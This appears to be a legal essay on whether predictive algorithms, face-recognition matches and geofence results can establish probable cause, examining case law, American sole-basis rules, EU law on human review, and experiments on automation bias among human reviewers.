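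Brennan-Marquez imagines New York police applying for a warrant after a tool displays "285 Court St., Apt. 2L". When the judge asks why they think they have probable cause, they answer only that the tool is right 80% of the time. Brennan-Marquez asks whether the judge should sign. If so, he adds, it is hard to see why the city needs the judge, since a machine could issue a warrant whenever the tool displayed an address.

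The argument for signing is short:

1. Probable cause for a search is a fair probability that police will find evidence in the place.
2. The alert gives a fair probability that illegal weapons are in apartment 2L.
3. So the alert gives probable cause.

An 80% chance is high enough for all but one of the judges who gave McCauliff a figure for probable cause, and at that rate police search one innocent household for every four where they find evidence. Yet many people feel that the judge should refuse the warrant. They usually say that the police lack individualized suspicion, meaning suspicion based on facts about this person or place and not only on membership of a group. If they are right, either probable cause requires more than a fair probability, or the 80% is not really a probability about apartment 2L.

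### Dormitory rooms and gatecrashers

The standard example of a probability that would not satisfy a judge is Orin Kerr's hypothetical study that finds marijuana in 60% of a dormitory's rooms. Even Bambauer, who defends drug dogs on statistical grounds, concedes that a judge would reject a warrant based on a study showing drugs in 60% of a neighborhood's homes. The law professor Emily Berman (2020) points out in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* that it is hard to say what such a study lacks. A figure for one college's dormitories is specific to that college but general in that it applies to every room there.

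The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a similar puzzle about civil trials in 1977. A rodeo's organizers count 1,000 people in the seats but have sold only 499 admissions, so 501 people must have sneaked in. The organizers issued no tickets. They pick one spectator and sue him for the price of admission. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1%, so they should win if a probability above one half is enough. They could then sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admissions, although 499 of the spectators had already paid.

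Most people think the organizers should lose the first suit. The law professor David Kaye suggested in 1979 that the gap in the evidence may explain why. The organizers could have looked for someone who saw this man climb the fence, and if they offer no such witness, a court may suspect that none exists. Kerr makes much the same point about the dormitory. The argument is weaker against a search than against a verdict, because police can use a search to find missing evidence, while a verdict ends the matter.

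The dormitory and the rodeo also differ from the Contraband Detector in their likelihood ratios. The dormitory study reports only a base rate, which gives police no more reason to search one room than the room next door, so its likelihood ratio for any particular room is 1. An alert from the Detector is about a particular apartment in the sense that it raises the odds for that apartment far more than for its neighbors. Suppose that 2% of New York apartments contain illegal weapons. An alert for apartment 2L that is right 80% of the time raises the odds for 2L from 1:49 to 4:1, a likelihood ratio of 196, and barely changes the odds for apartment 2M.

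A critic can reply that the tool has merely defined a group in a more complicated way. The group consists of all the apartments that share certain combinations of facts, and 80% of them contain weapons. Apartment 2L is one member of that group, just as a room is one member of the dormitory. The critic is right, but the same is true of evidence that nobody calls statistical. A driver who sweats, avoids the officer's eyes and contradicts himself belongs to the group of drivers who do those things, and only some of them are carrying drugs.

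### The same 80% from a witness, a dog and a model

Suppose police apply for three warrants to search apartment 2L, each based on a kind of report or alert that is right 80% of the time. The first relies on a neighbor who reports seeing a machine gun there, the second on a gunpowder-sniffing dog that alerted at the door, and the third on the Contraband Detector. A judge would probably sign the first two without much thought but hesitate over the third, although the probability is the same in all three.

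The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that individualized evidence has a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A neighbor reports a gun because she saw it, and a dog alerts because it smelled the powder. Without the gun, probably neither would have reacted. A flagging system's alert may depend on a tenant's age, his neighborhood and an old arrest, all of which would be the same if he had never owned a gun.

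Thomson's test explains the judge's hesitation better than the word "statistical" does. It also explains why a file hash match seems so different from a prediction, though software produces both. The file's contents caused the match, so police who rely on it are not guessing based on what kind of person owns the account.

Some models would pass the test, however. If the tool flagged 2L because someone there kept buying ammunition that fits only a machine gun, the alert would be connected to the weapon in the same way as the neighbor's report. The officers can't tell the judge which kind of alert they have, because they don't know which facts the tool used. The test also seems to exclude too much, since detectives rely on motive, which is a cause of the crime and not an effect of it.

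The kind of fact also matters for a practical reason. If police search 2L and find nothing, a sensible neighbor will not report the same gun next month, but a tool that relies on age, address and an old arrest will flag the apartment again unless someone updates it with the search result. It can therefore wrongly flag the same innocent household repeatedly.

### A tavern and a pickup truck

The Supreme Court has never ruled on anything like the Contraband Detector. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin, and they also patted down the dozen or so customers. An officer felt a cigarette pack on Ventura Ybarra, returned to him a few minutes later, and found heroin in the pack. The Court held that the search was illegal because police needed probable cause about Ybarra in particular, and his "mere propinquity" to people they suspected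 was not enough.

The Court's wording in *Ybarra* favors critics of statistical suspicion, who can quote it for the principle that membership of a group is never enough. But the search would also have failed under a purely numerical rule. Nobody in the case showed that most customers carried heroin, and if two of the 12 did, the chance that any given customer did was 17%, below nearly every proposed threshold.

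*Kansas v. Glover* points the other way. The Court let a deputy assume that Charles Glover, whose license had been revoked, was driving his own truck, and it did not ask for figures on how often owners drive their own trucks. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only dissenter, warned that the majority's reasoning could let police stop people based on a demographic profile. The majority answered that the deputy had more than a profile, because he knew that this truck's owner had a revoked license.

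So police may combine a generalization with a fact about an individual, at least for a brief stop. The officers at apartment 2L have a generalization of sorts (the tool is usually right) but cannot name any fact about the tenant. Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence in *Glover* also shows that the reason behind a generalization can matter a great deal. Kansas usually revokes a license for serious or repeated driving offenses, and she thought someone with that history might well keep driving without one. She would have seen the case differently if the state had taken Glover's license for a reason unrelated to his driving, such as unpaid fees. When an alert comes without an explanation, a judge cannot examine the reason behind it in this way.

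### Brennan-Marquez: the police must be able to explain

Brennan-Marquez argues that probable cause requires more than a fair probability of wrongdoing. In his view, the inference must also be plausible, which means that the police can explain why the facts they observed point to a crime. A person can work out that an inference is likely without understanding why, but judging whether it is plausible means asking whether the suspected crime would explain the known facts. He adds that in older English "probable" was closer in meaning to "provable" than to "statistically likely".

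If the officers could tell the judge that the tenant of 2L had ordered parts for converting rifles into machine guns, she could test whether the story makes sense and weigh it against the best innocent explanation, such as that he is a licensed gunsmith. She could also check that the police had not relied on something the law protects, such as his religion or the political meetings he attends. She can do none of this if they give her only an address and the flagging system's success rate.

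Until recently, courts never had to choose between explanations and accuracy, because making officers explain themselves was also how judges kept searches reasonably accurate. Software can make accurate predictions without explaining them. Brennan-Marquez defends the role of judges on the ground that judging depends less on intelligence than on prudence, by which he means balancing values that sometimes conflict, including the avoidance of errors. He thinks it is a mistake to argue that machines are not clever enough to replace judges, because he expects machines to keep improving.

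He would let an officer cite an alert as one fact among others, as with a drug dog's alert, provided that people can understand it. That rules out software whose workings are secret, or public but too complex for a person to trace. Nobody can trace what happens in a dog's nose either, but the best answer to that objection is probably that a dog's alert means only that the dog smells drugs, and everyone can see why that suggests drugs are present.

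The serious objection is that choosing a tool police can explain could lead them to search more innocent people. Suppose they replaced the opaque Contraband Detector with an explainable tool that is right only 60% of the time. To find weapons in 600 homes, they would search 400 innocent households with the explainable tool and 150 with the Contraband Detector. Brennan-Marquez can consistently argue that letting a judge examine the decisions justifies the 250 additional mistaken searches, but that would be hard to defend to the households searched.

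### Berman: no probability is high enough

Berman imagines an officer who stops a car for rolling through a stoplight and runs the plate. A computer model that is right 80% of the time predicts that the car is carrying drugs, and the officer opens the trunk and finds them. Berman thinks that individualized suspicion requires accuracy but that no statistical likelihood, however high, is sufficient for it. She argues that, besides reducing mistakes, requiring individualized suspicion protects human dignity, personal autonomy and procedural justice, and that relying on probabilities alone disregards these three values.

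If the model flagged the car in her example because of the driver's age, job and zip code, the police have arguably treated him as a member of a group rather than as an individual. His own choices hardly affected the result, so he could not have avoided suspicion by behaving well. He also has little to say in reply, because he cannot give an innocent reason for being 24 as he could for something he did.

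Berman's view explains what is wrong with the dormitory search better than Brennan-Marquez's does. Everyone can understand the dormitory study and why it makes drugs likely, so a lack of explanation cannot be the whole problem. The drawback of her rule is that a judge would have to refuse a warrant to search for a weapon even if the prediction behind it were right 99.9% of the time, but could grant one on the word of an informant who was right half the time.

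How widely the objection applies also depends on what counts as merely probabilistic evidence, and Berman accepts that the line between individual and general evidence is very hard to draw. Under Thomson's test, the objection would apply to predictions from age and zip code but not to a hash match or an alert based on what the driver had bought that week.

### Rich: one fact among others

In a 2016 article, the law professor Michael Rich argued that a purely algorithmic finding of suspicion conflicts with the totality-of-the-circumstances approach, because an algorithm uses only the data it is given and an officer may know other things that matter. So an alert may count toward suspicion in proportion to its reliability, but a person must still consider it together with everything else before there is probable cause.

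On this reasoning, the alert does not give a fair probability for apartment 2L, because the 80% is an average over all the addresses the tool names. Suppose that in every 1,000 alerts, 100 of the 200 wrong ones concern apartments whose suspicious tenant has moved out. An officer who read the names on the mailboxes could remove those, and the remaining alerts would be right 89% of the time. An alert for an apartment with a new tenant would be no evidence against that tenant, whatever the tool's average.

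Rich's position fits *Gates* well and requires less than Berman's, but it is weak when the officer investigates and learns nothing new. The totality of the circumstances is then the alert and an unremarkable mailbox, and if 80% was not enough before, it is unclear why it should be enough now. A defender of Rich's view could answer that police have now ruled out the obvious innocent explanations, but that would make the rule about how carefully police must investigate rather than what kind of evidence an alert is.

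### The reply that all evidence is statistical

Several scholars think the critics misdescribe ordinary evidence, which also relies on generalizations. Frederick Schauer argued in a 2003 book that the law should use statistically sound generalizations, and Ronald Bacigal thinks statistical evidence is as valid as any other. A judge believes the neighbor in 2L because neighbors who say they have seen a gun are usually telling the truth. Bambauer pointed out that an officer's hunch about a nervous driver also has an error rate.

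Supporters of statistical prediction argue that a prediction becomes more individual as the model uses more facts. A study of dormitories gives every student the same 60% probability. If police also knew which students had bought digital scales, they might put those students at 90% and the rest at 55%, and each further fact would separate the students more. A model that weighs 100 facts about a person uses more information about him than an officer who saw his car, his clothes and his skin color. Supporters also argue that a model would limit the discretion that lets officers act on prejudice.

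Berman accepts the concern about prejudice but thinks the supporters count the benefits of statistics and ignore the drawbacks. The claim about 100 facts also needs qualifying, because the number of facts matters less than what they are and whether they are current. A hundred details about a tenant's age, income and relatives could still amount to a stereotype, while a single receipt for a conversion kit would be good evidence.

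Suspicion also seems less individual, according to the law professor Sherry Colb, when police know in advance that a certain share of their searches will be mistaken. A department that acts on 1,000 of the tool's alerts knows that it will search about 200 innocent households, whereas a detective with an informant can believe in every case that he has the right home. But the detective's department also makes mistakes at a fairly steady rate, and Bambauer's figures for ordinary drug warrants suggest that this rate is higher. If so, it seems odd to prefer the detective's method just because nobody has counted its mistakes.

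Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares would go further and abandon individualized suspicion. They take the randomized checkpoint as their model because it spreads the burden evenly instead of letting officers choose whom to stop. Where few people are guilty, random searches mostly find nothing, as happened at the Florida roadblocks.

The causal test and the accuracy figures seem to me the most useful parts of this dispute for a judge, but neither is available for 2L unless someone discloses what the tool uses.

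### Traffic stops that begin with a prediction

American police already act on predictions of this kind but rarely have to defend them in court. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* described the Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams of Border Patrol, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The teams study people's financial activity and other data, then have local police pull them over.

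Kyle Olson was driving across Montana in May 2026 when Sergeant James Beck of the state highway patrol stopped him, officially because something obstructed his license plate. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, a Border Patrol analyst had found financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", looked up Olson's criminal history and sent the information to Beck. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and prosecutors later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) reports that Olson learned of the analyst's role from a DHS document he received while preparing his defense.

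The prediction was right in that the car contained marijuana. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports that Olson had brought it from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking it home to Wisconsin. A job like that might produce finances that look like a drug dealer's, and many people with such jobs carry no drugs. A judge who knew the pattern could weigh that innocent explanation. Beck's report mentions only that the analyst had identified a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking", which is as bare a conclusion as those in the affidavits the Supreme Court criticized in *Gates*.

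The stop did not legally depend on the prediction, because the obstructed plate justified it under *Whren*, whatever Beck's real motive. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), he could then hold Olson only as long as it took to deal with the plate, unless he had reasonable suspicion of something else. The ACLU of Maine complains that officers justify searches with consent from intimidated drivers and probable cause from unreliable dog sniffs. If every step has some other justification, no court has to decide whether the prediction amounted to individualized suspicion.

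The answer would be different if Olson's plate had been perfectly visible, because prosecutors would have had to show what the Border Patrol knew. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop a man because of another department's bulletin, provided that the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion. The Border Patrol has refused to tell reporters what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants for the records. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* (2026) raises the concern that the agency is breaking privacy statutes.

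The Border Patrol also makes predictions from license plates. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes an algorithm that flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Local officers then find a traffic violation and make what they call a "whisper stop". Former officials told the reporters that the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its plate readers.

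Nobody outside the agency can say how accurate these predictions are. One former agent claimed that his program in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. An official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy, found nothing in a car he had stopped at the Border Patrol's request, and said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". If 85% of searches found contraband, police would search about one innocent driver for every six finds, but if Babb's remark were literally true of these stops, they would search nine innocent drivers for every find.

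Babb stopped the driver, Alek Schott, in 2022. Schott had driven from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight in a hotel, met a colleague and gone with her to a business meeting. Deputies held him for more than an hour. He sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, which won the verdict against Bexar County in September 2026. Unlike the alert on apartment 2L, the suspicion about Schott came with an understandable explanation, because a drug courier might also make a quick trip to the border region. But it was a poor reason to suspect him, since far more people make such trips for work or family than to smuggle drugs. An officer who can explain his suspicion may still be wrong nearly every time, so Brennan-Marquez's requirement protects drivers only if the judge seriously considers the innocent explanation or asks how often the officer's explanation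 has proved right.

Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's case shows how harm can continue after a search finds no contraband. Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him in February 2025 for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone, after the Border Patrol asked them to stop him. He agreed to a search. Officers found no contraband but arrested him for money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers of its parcel service. The cash may have looked more suspicious to officers who already believed the Border Patrol's tip. Prosecutors never filed charges, and the employer estimates that it spent $20,000 on legal fees.

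### Searching many people's data to find one suspect

Police sometimes use a warrant to search many people's data for a single offender. The best-known kind is the geofence warrant, as in *Chatrie*. Investigators draw a boundary around a crime scene and require a company to identify phones that were inside it at the time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

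The police in *Chatrie* had no suspect, but they had video of the credit union's robber apparently talking on a phone. Google first gave them anonymous location records for 19 users who had been inside the boundary during the hour around the robbery. Police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, inside and outside the boundary. Police then picked three and learned their names, including Chatrie's. His phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right afterward.

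If there was a 50% chance that the robber's phone was in Google's records, the search as a whole had a 50% chance of turning up evidence, but each of the 19 users had a 2.6% chance of being the robber. If narrowing the list to nine users and then three never dropped the robber, and the 50% stayed the same, that chance rose to 5.6% for each of the nine and 17% for each of the three. Whether police had probable cause may depend on which of these probabilities a court uses.

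The government argued that police had probable cause to believe Google had information that would help solve the crime, which treats Google's records as one place to search. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration, although they did not suspect anyone at the newspaper. Chatrie compared the warrant to the general warrants the Fourth Amendment forbids and argued that it left too much for the officers to decide. By the reasoning of *Ybarra*, being near a robbery is no better evidence against a phone's owner than being in a tavern where the bartender sells heroin is against a customer.

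The U.S. Supreme Court left this dispute to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, but Kagan's opinion for the Court helps both sides. She described probable cause as a fair probability that the place to be searched holds the materials sought and that they will help to catch or convict a criminal, which fits the government's theory. But she also emphasized that users reasonably regard their location history as their own, even though Google stores it, and that makes it harder to treat 19 people's records as one company's files.

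Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The magistrate had approved them in advance, without any criteria for choosing which users police could examine more closely. Officers at first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The data they received showed three people traveling to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Police could easily meet Jackson's objection by returning to the magistrate before each step. Once they had three candidates, they could have explained why one phone's movements fit the robbery, which is suspicion about an individual even on Berman's view.

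Police can search other kinds of data this way. After an arson killed five members of a family in Denver in 2020, police obtained a warrant for Google accounts used to search for the address of the house. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because police lacked individual probable cause against the people whose searches it covered. The court admitted the evidence anyway because the officers had acted in good faith.

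Geofence warrants to Google may be over, whatever the Fourth Circuit decides in *Chatrie*. In July 2025 Google moved users' location history from its servers to their phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received them, but Google is the only company known to have responded.

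## Sole ground or one input: what human judgement adds to an alert

Police in Arizona arrested Jorge Molina for murder after a geofence search showed that a phone logged in to his accounts had been at the scene. His lawsuit, described in Fan's law review article *Suspecting with Data* (2025), alleges that police ignored evidence that his stepfather used his phone and car. The location data may well have been correct, but it only showed where the phone was, and someone had to ask who was carrying it. Whether the law requires police to ask such a question before they act depends on the legal status of an alert.

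### Sufficient, a tip or a lead

The law can treat an alert as enough by itself to justify a search, as a tip that needs corroboration, or as a lead that tells police whom to investigate but doesn't count toward probable cause.

Under *Harris*, a certified dog's alert is enough for probable cause unless the defendant successfully challenges it. The best argument for letting an alert justify a search by itself is that some alerts are accurate enough. If a system's alerts have been right 60% of the time in similar searches, they exceed what most judges say probable cause requires. Requiring other evidence as well would block some justified searches and encourage officers to pad their reports with observations nobody can check, such as a driver's nervousness. An exact hash match is the strongest candidate for a sole ground, at least for opening the file or searching the account that held it.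 A face match under NIST's best conditions would also qualify, but only if the officer could tell the judge which software, threshold and picture produced it.

*Florida v. J.L.* is the model for treating an alert as a tip. An anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. He did, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the search was illegal, because a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", and not only in identifying a particular person. Suppose such callers are right about the gun 20% of the time. Officers who confirm the plaid shirt learn nothing about the gun, because a caller who invented the gun could see the shirt just as well. The shirt has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance of a gun is still 20%.

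The argument for treating an alert as one input is that this gives it roughly the weight it deserves. The stronger the alert, the less support it needs, as *Gates* would suggest. This works well for gunshot alerts, stolen-plate alerts and weapon cameras, because an officer can usually check who was near the shot, whether the plate is the listed one, or what the object is. It works badly for a travel-pattern alert, because there may be nothing to check except the trip that set it off. In *J.L.*, the Court refused to make a general exception to its test for guns. It left open whether a report of a bomb would need as much support, and whether officials in places such as airports and schools could act on less. A school's gun-detection camera might therefore get more lenient treatment than one on a street.

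New York's police department policy, quoted by Fan, treats a face match as "an investigative lead only". Maryland's *Final Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) uses the same term and warns that a result is not a positive identification without further investigation. The argument for treating a match only as a lead is that an alert has served its purpose once it identifies someone to investigate. A magistrate who reads the word "match" may give it too much weight, and detectives who cannot use the match have to find other evidence. This approach suits face matches from poor pictures and predictions that nobody can explain.

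Treating a match strictly as a lead, however, discards evidence. In the earlier search of ten million faces, each person started with a one-in-20-million chance of being the culprit, and the match raised it to 4.3%. If a magistrate can count the match, other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 22 brings the chance to 50%. If she has to ignore it, the other evidence needs a ratio of about 20 million. DNA could meet that requirement, but the suspect driving a similar car could not. In practice, the magistrate would assume that police had some reason to look at this man, and she would have to guess at the evidence the rule had withheld from her.

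### What American sole-basis rules say

A sole-basis rule forbids police to rely on an alert alone. Most American rules of this kind concern face matches, and they differ on whether to treat the match as a tip or as a lead. In December 2025, the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws on the technology, but not all of these laws contain a sole-basis rule.

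Under the law Washington passed in 2020, as published by the Washington State Legislature, police may not use a match as "the sole basis to establish probable cause in a criminal investigation", but they may combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence. The rule covers arrests and most searches, since both require probable cause. It does not require the other evidence to be independent of the match, so a witness picking the matched photograph out of a lineup would apparently be enough.

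The Maryland General Assembly's 2024 law, *Senate Bill 182*, is stricter on that point. Results "may not serve as the sole basis to establish probable cause", and police need "additional, independently obtained evidence". The rule applies throughout a criminal investigation or proceeding, so it should cover arrests without a warrant. Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 2-502* shows that prosecutors may offer a match as evidence only to obtain a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, so a jury should not hear about it.

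The Maryland wording is ambiguous in a way that could decide cases. It asks for additional evidence "establishing probable cause or a positive identification". If that evidence must establish probable cause by itself, the match is only a lead and doesn't count toward probable cause. If the match and the other evidence may establish it together, the match counts as a tip would. Suppose the match gives a 20% chance that police have the right man, and a neighbor's report of a car like his at the scene has a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they make it 71% likely that he is guilty, but few judges would approve an arrest based on the car alone.

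Lineups raise a similar doubt about independence. According to Government Technology, the ACLU of Maryland asked the state police, while they were preparing the model policy, to make clear that a lineup generated with face recognition is not independent evidence. Porcha Woodruff's case supports the request, because the software chose the photograph that the witness picked.

Virginia went furthest toward treating a match as a lead. For four years, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* barred state police from including a match in an affidavit for a search or arrest warrant, while letting defendants use one as evidence of innocence. That asymmetry makes sense because a match to someone else can raise a reasonable doubt even if it is too weak to justify arresting that person. But the rule did not cover arrests without a warrant, and it required the same omission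 that misled the magistrate in Cleveland. A better rule would have officers disclose the match and tell the magistrate how little weight it should carry.

Virginia also required software that had found at least 98% of true matches in NIST's tests, with only small differences in performance between racial groups. The 98% minimum applies to sensitivity, so it would not stop an agency from choosing a threshold so low that most of the people on each list were innocent.

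The Virginia rule has lapsed. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the act behind it among those expiring in 2026. For campus police, a ban on buying or using the technology without express statutory authority replaced the rule on July 1, 2026, according to the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*.

A 2024 California bill would have explicitly covered arrests, searches and warrants. It would also have told judges not to grant a warrant based only on a match, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Several men whom police had wrongly arrested after face matches opposed the bill as too weak, according to Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*. Their objection is understandable, since almost anything added to the match can satisfy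 a rule against relying *solely* on it.

Montana and Utah regulate an earlier step by requiring police to get a warrant before they run a face search, with exceptions for emergencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Status of state laws on facial recognition surveillance*. Police can usually meet that requirement with a picture of someone committing a crime, because the picture shows that a crime occurred. The requirement limits how often police search, but it doesn't protect an innocent person whose photograph the search returns.

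### Corroboration that the match did not produce

Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a face match, settled his lawsuit against the city in the summer of 2024. Under the settlement, police may not seek an arrest warrant based solely on a match or go straight from a match to a witness identification, Royal Examiner reports. They must first find other evidence that connects the suspect to the crime. This would have prevented Woodruff's arrest, which followed a match and a lineup with nothing in between. The settlement is harder to ignore than an ordinary department policy because a court can enforce it.

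Fan proposes applying similar limits everywhere, so that a face match, or the result of a geofence or keyword warrant, would never be enough for an arrest without corroboration. None of them could then be enough for a conviction, which requires far more evidence. Legislators, the committees that write rules of evidence, or judges could adopt the requirement. The judge in *Osorio* has since taken much the same position on arrests. Fan's proposal does not cover searches, although searching the wrong family's home can also do a lot of harm.

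She thinks department policies are inadequate, and the case of Kylese Perryman supports her. Police in Minnesota wrongly arrested him for a series of violent robberies after Hennepin County detectives relied on a face match, even though the county's training manual required independent verification. When Perryman sued, a federal court dismissed his claim against the county because he had to show that its own policy or custom caused the arrest, and the detectives had broken the policy.

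Fan would also exclude corroboration that is largely a product of the match. In *People v. Reyes*, a 2020 New York case about stolen packages, the software returned one person. Department policy forbade an arrest on the match alone, so a detective compared the video with Reyes's mugshot and tattoos and swore that he recognized him. Fan calls this a farcical way around the policy. Her criticism is fair for the face, since the detective was looking at the same features as the software and already knew its result. It is less convincing for the tattoos, which a face algorithm does not compare. In Michael Oliver's case, tattoos would have cleared an innocent man. The detective still needed a way to examine them without knowing what he was supposed to find, such as having a colleague write down the thief's tattoos before seeing the mugshot.

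Harvey Murphy's case shows what can happen when the corroboration for a match depends on the match itself. A store's security staff told Houston police that face recognition had identified an armed robber as Murphy, who was in California at the time of the robbery. His lawsuit alleges that the same staff had prepared the witness who then picked his photograph, and that three inmates beat and sexually assaulted him in jail before his lawyer got him released. If the staff did prepare the witness, the identification was not independent evidence, and police may have counted a single error twice.

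### Europe asks for a person

American sole-basis rules generally require evidence beyond the alert, while European law more often requires that a person take part in the decision, which may not add any evidence.

Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police use of personal data, requires member states to prohibit "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them. National or EU law can authorize exceptions but must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene. An officer nearly always makes the final decision to arrest, so on a literal reading the article rarely applies.

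In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice read a similar rule more broadly. It held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. If courts read Article 11 the same way, an officer who signs off on every match would not satisfy it. However, the SCHUFA ruling concerned the general data protection law and involved lending rather than policing.

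The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face from a security camera and a database, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A broad exception removes this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Mistakes in these areas can lead to detention. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay it for such systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

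Other parts of the Act come closer to an American sole-basis rule. Since February 2025, the Act has barred police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a live face-recognition alert. It has also banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. That condition resembles Thomson's causal test, and the imaginary Contraband Detector would have trouble meeting it if it relied on a tenant's age and neighborhood.

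The Court of Justice examined human review most closely in Case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned a directive on air passengers' booking data. Governments compare the data with police databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel, and officials must review each match individually. Commission figures cited in the judgment show that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers rejected the matches for at least five of every six people the system flagged. If the reviewers were right, the PPV was at most about 17%.

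The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Governments may not use self-learning systems that change their criteria without human intervention, partly because a passenger might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged him. Member states must give reviewers clear criteria, and authorities should prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the computer's. These requirements are close to Brennan-Marquez's demand for an explanation, but the Court tied them to the passenger's right to challenge the decision.

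### How much a reviewer's agreement is worth

A reviewer's approval is evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio like any other. Let a be the share of correct alerts that the reviewer confirms and b the share of wrong alerts that he confirms. The odds after his approval are

odds after the alert × a/b

If an alert has a PPV of 20%, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, like the neighbor's report of the car, would raise the chance that the alert is correct to 71%. A reviewer who always agrees with the alert has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he confirms all the wrong alerts along with all the correct ones. The chance therefore stays at 20%, however senior or well trained he is. The table assumes a reviewer who confirms 90% of correct alerts.

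| Share of wrong alerts the reviewer confirms | Likelihood ratio of his approval | Chance that a confirmed alert is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 22.5% | 4 | 50% |
| 9% | 10 | 71% |
| 1% | 90 | 96% |

To make a confirmed alert more likely right than wrong, the person checking alerts must reject more than three-quarters of the wrong ones. That is easy for a stolen-plate alert, since they can read the plate. It is much harder for a face match, where the wrong candidates are on the list because they look like the culprit.

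The same formula applies to the two-person check in the AI Act. If each reviewer confirms 90% of correct matches and half of the wrong ones, one approval raises the chance that a match is correct from 20% to 31%, and two independent approvals raise it to about 45%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and follows it, the chance stays at 31%, so the word "separately" in Article 14(5) is essential. Even separate reviewers may make the same mistake, because both see the same blurred picture.

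### What experiments show about reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. If a police reviewer approved 65% of wrong alerts and 97% of correct ones, his approval would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which would raise the chance that an alert was correct from 20% to 27%.

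*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments on the task a face reviewer performs. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. The help made them more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to catch its mistakes, even when it erred only on pairs that unaided people judged correctly more than 89% of the time.

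Irrelevant information can mislead a reviewer too. In a simulation that psychologists published in 2025, 149 people compared a culprit's face with three candidates that a face search had supposedly returned. The researchers randomly gave the candidates high, medium or low confidence scores. Participants tended to think the face with the high score looked most like the culprit, and they picked that person most often. In another task, they did the same with a candidate who supposedly had a record of similar crimes. The participants were not detectives, but the result gives agencies a reason to hide scores and records from reviewers until they have written down their own judgment.

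More recent work suggests that the problem extends to chatbots. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with working without the assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the pattern.

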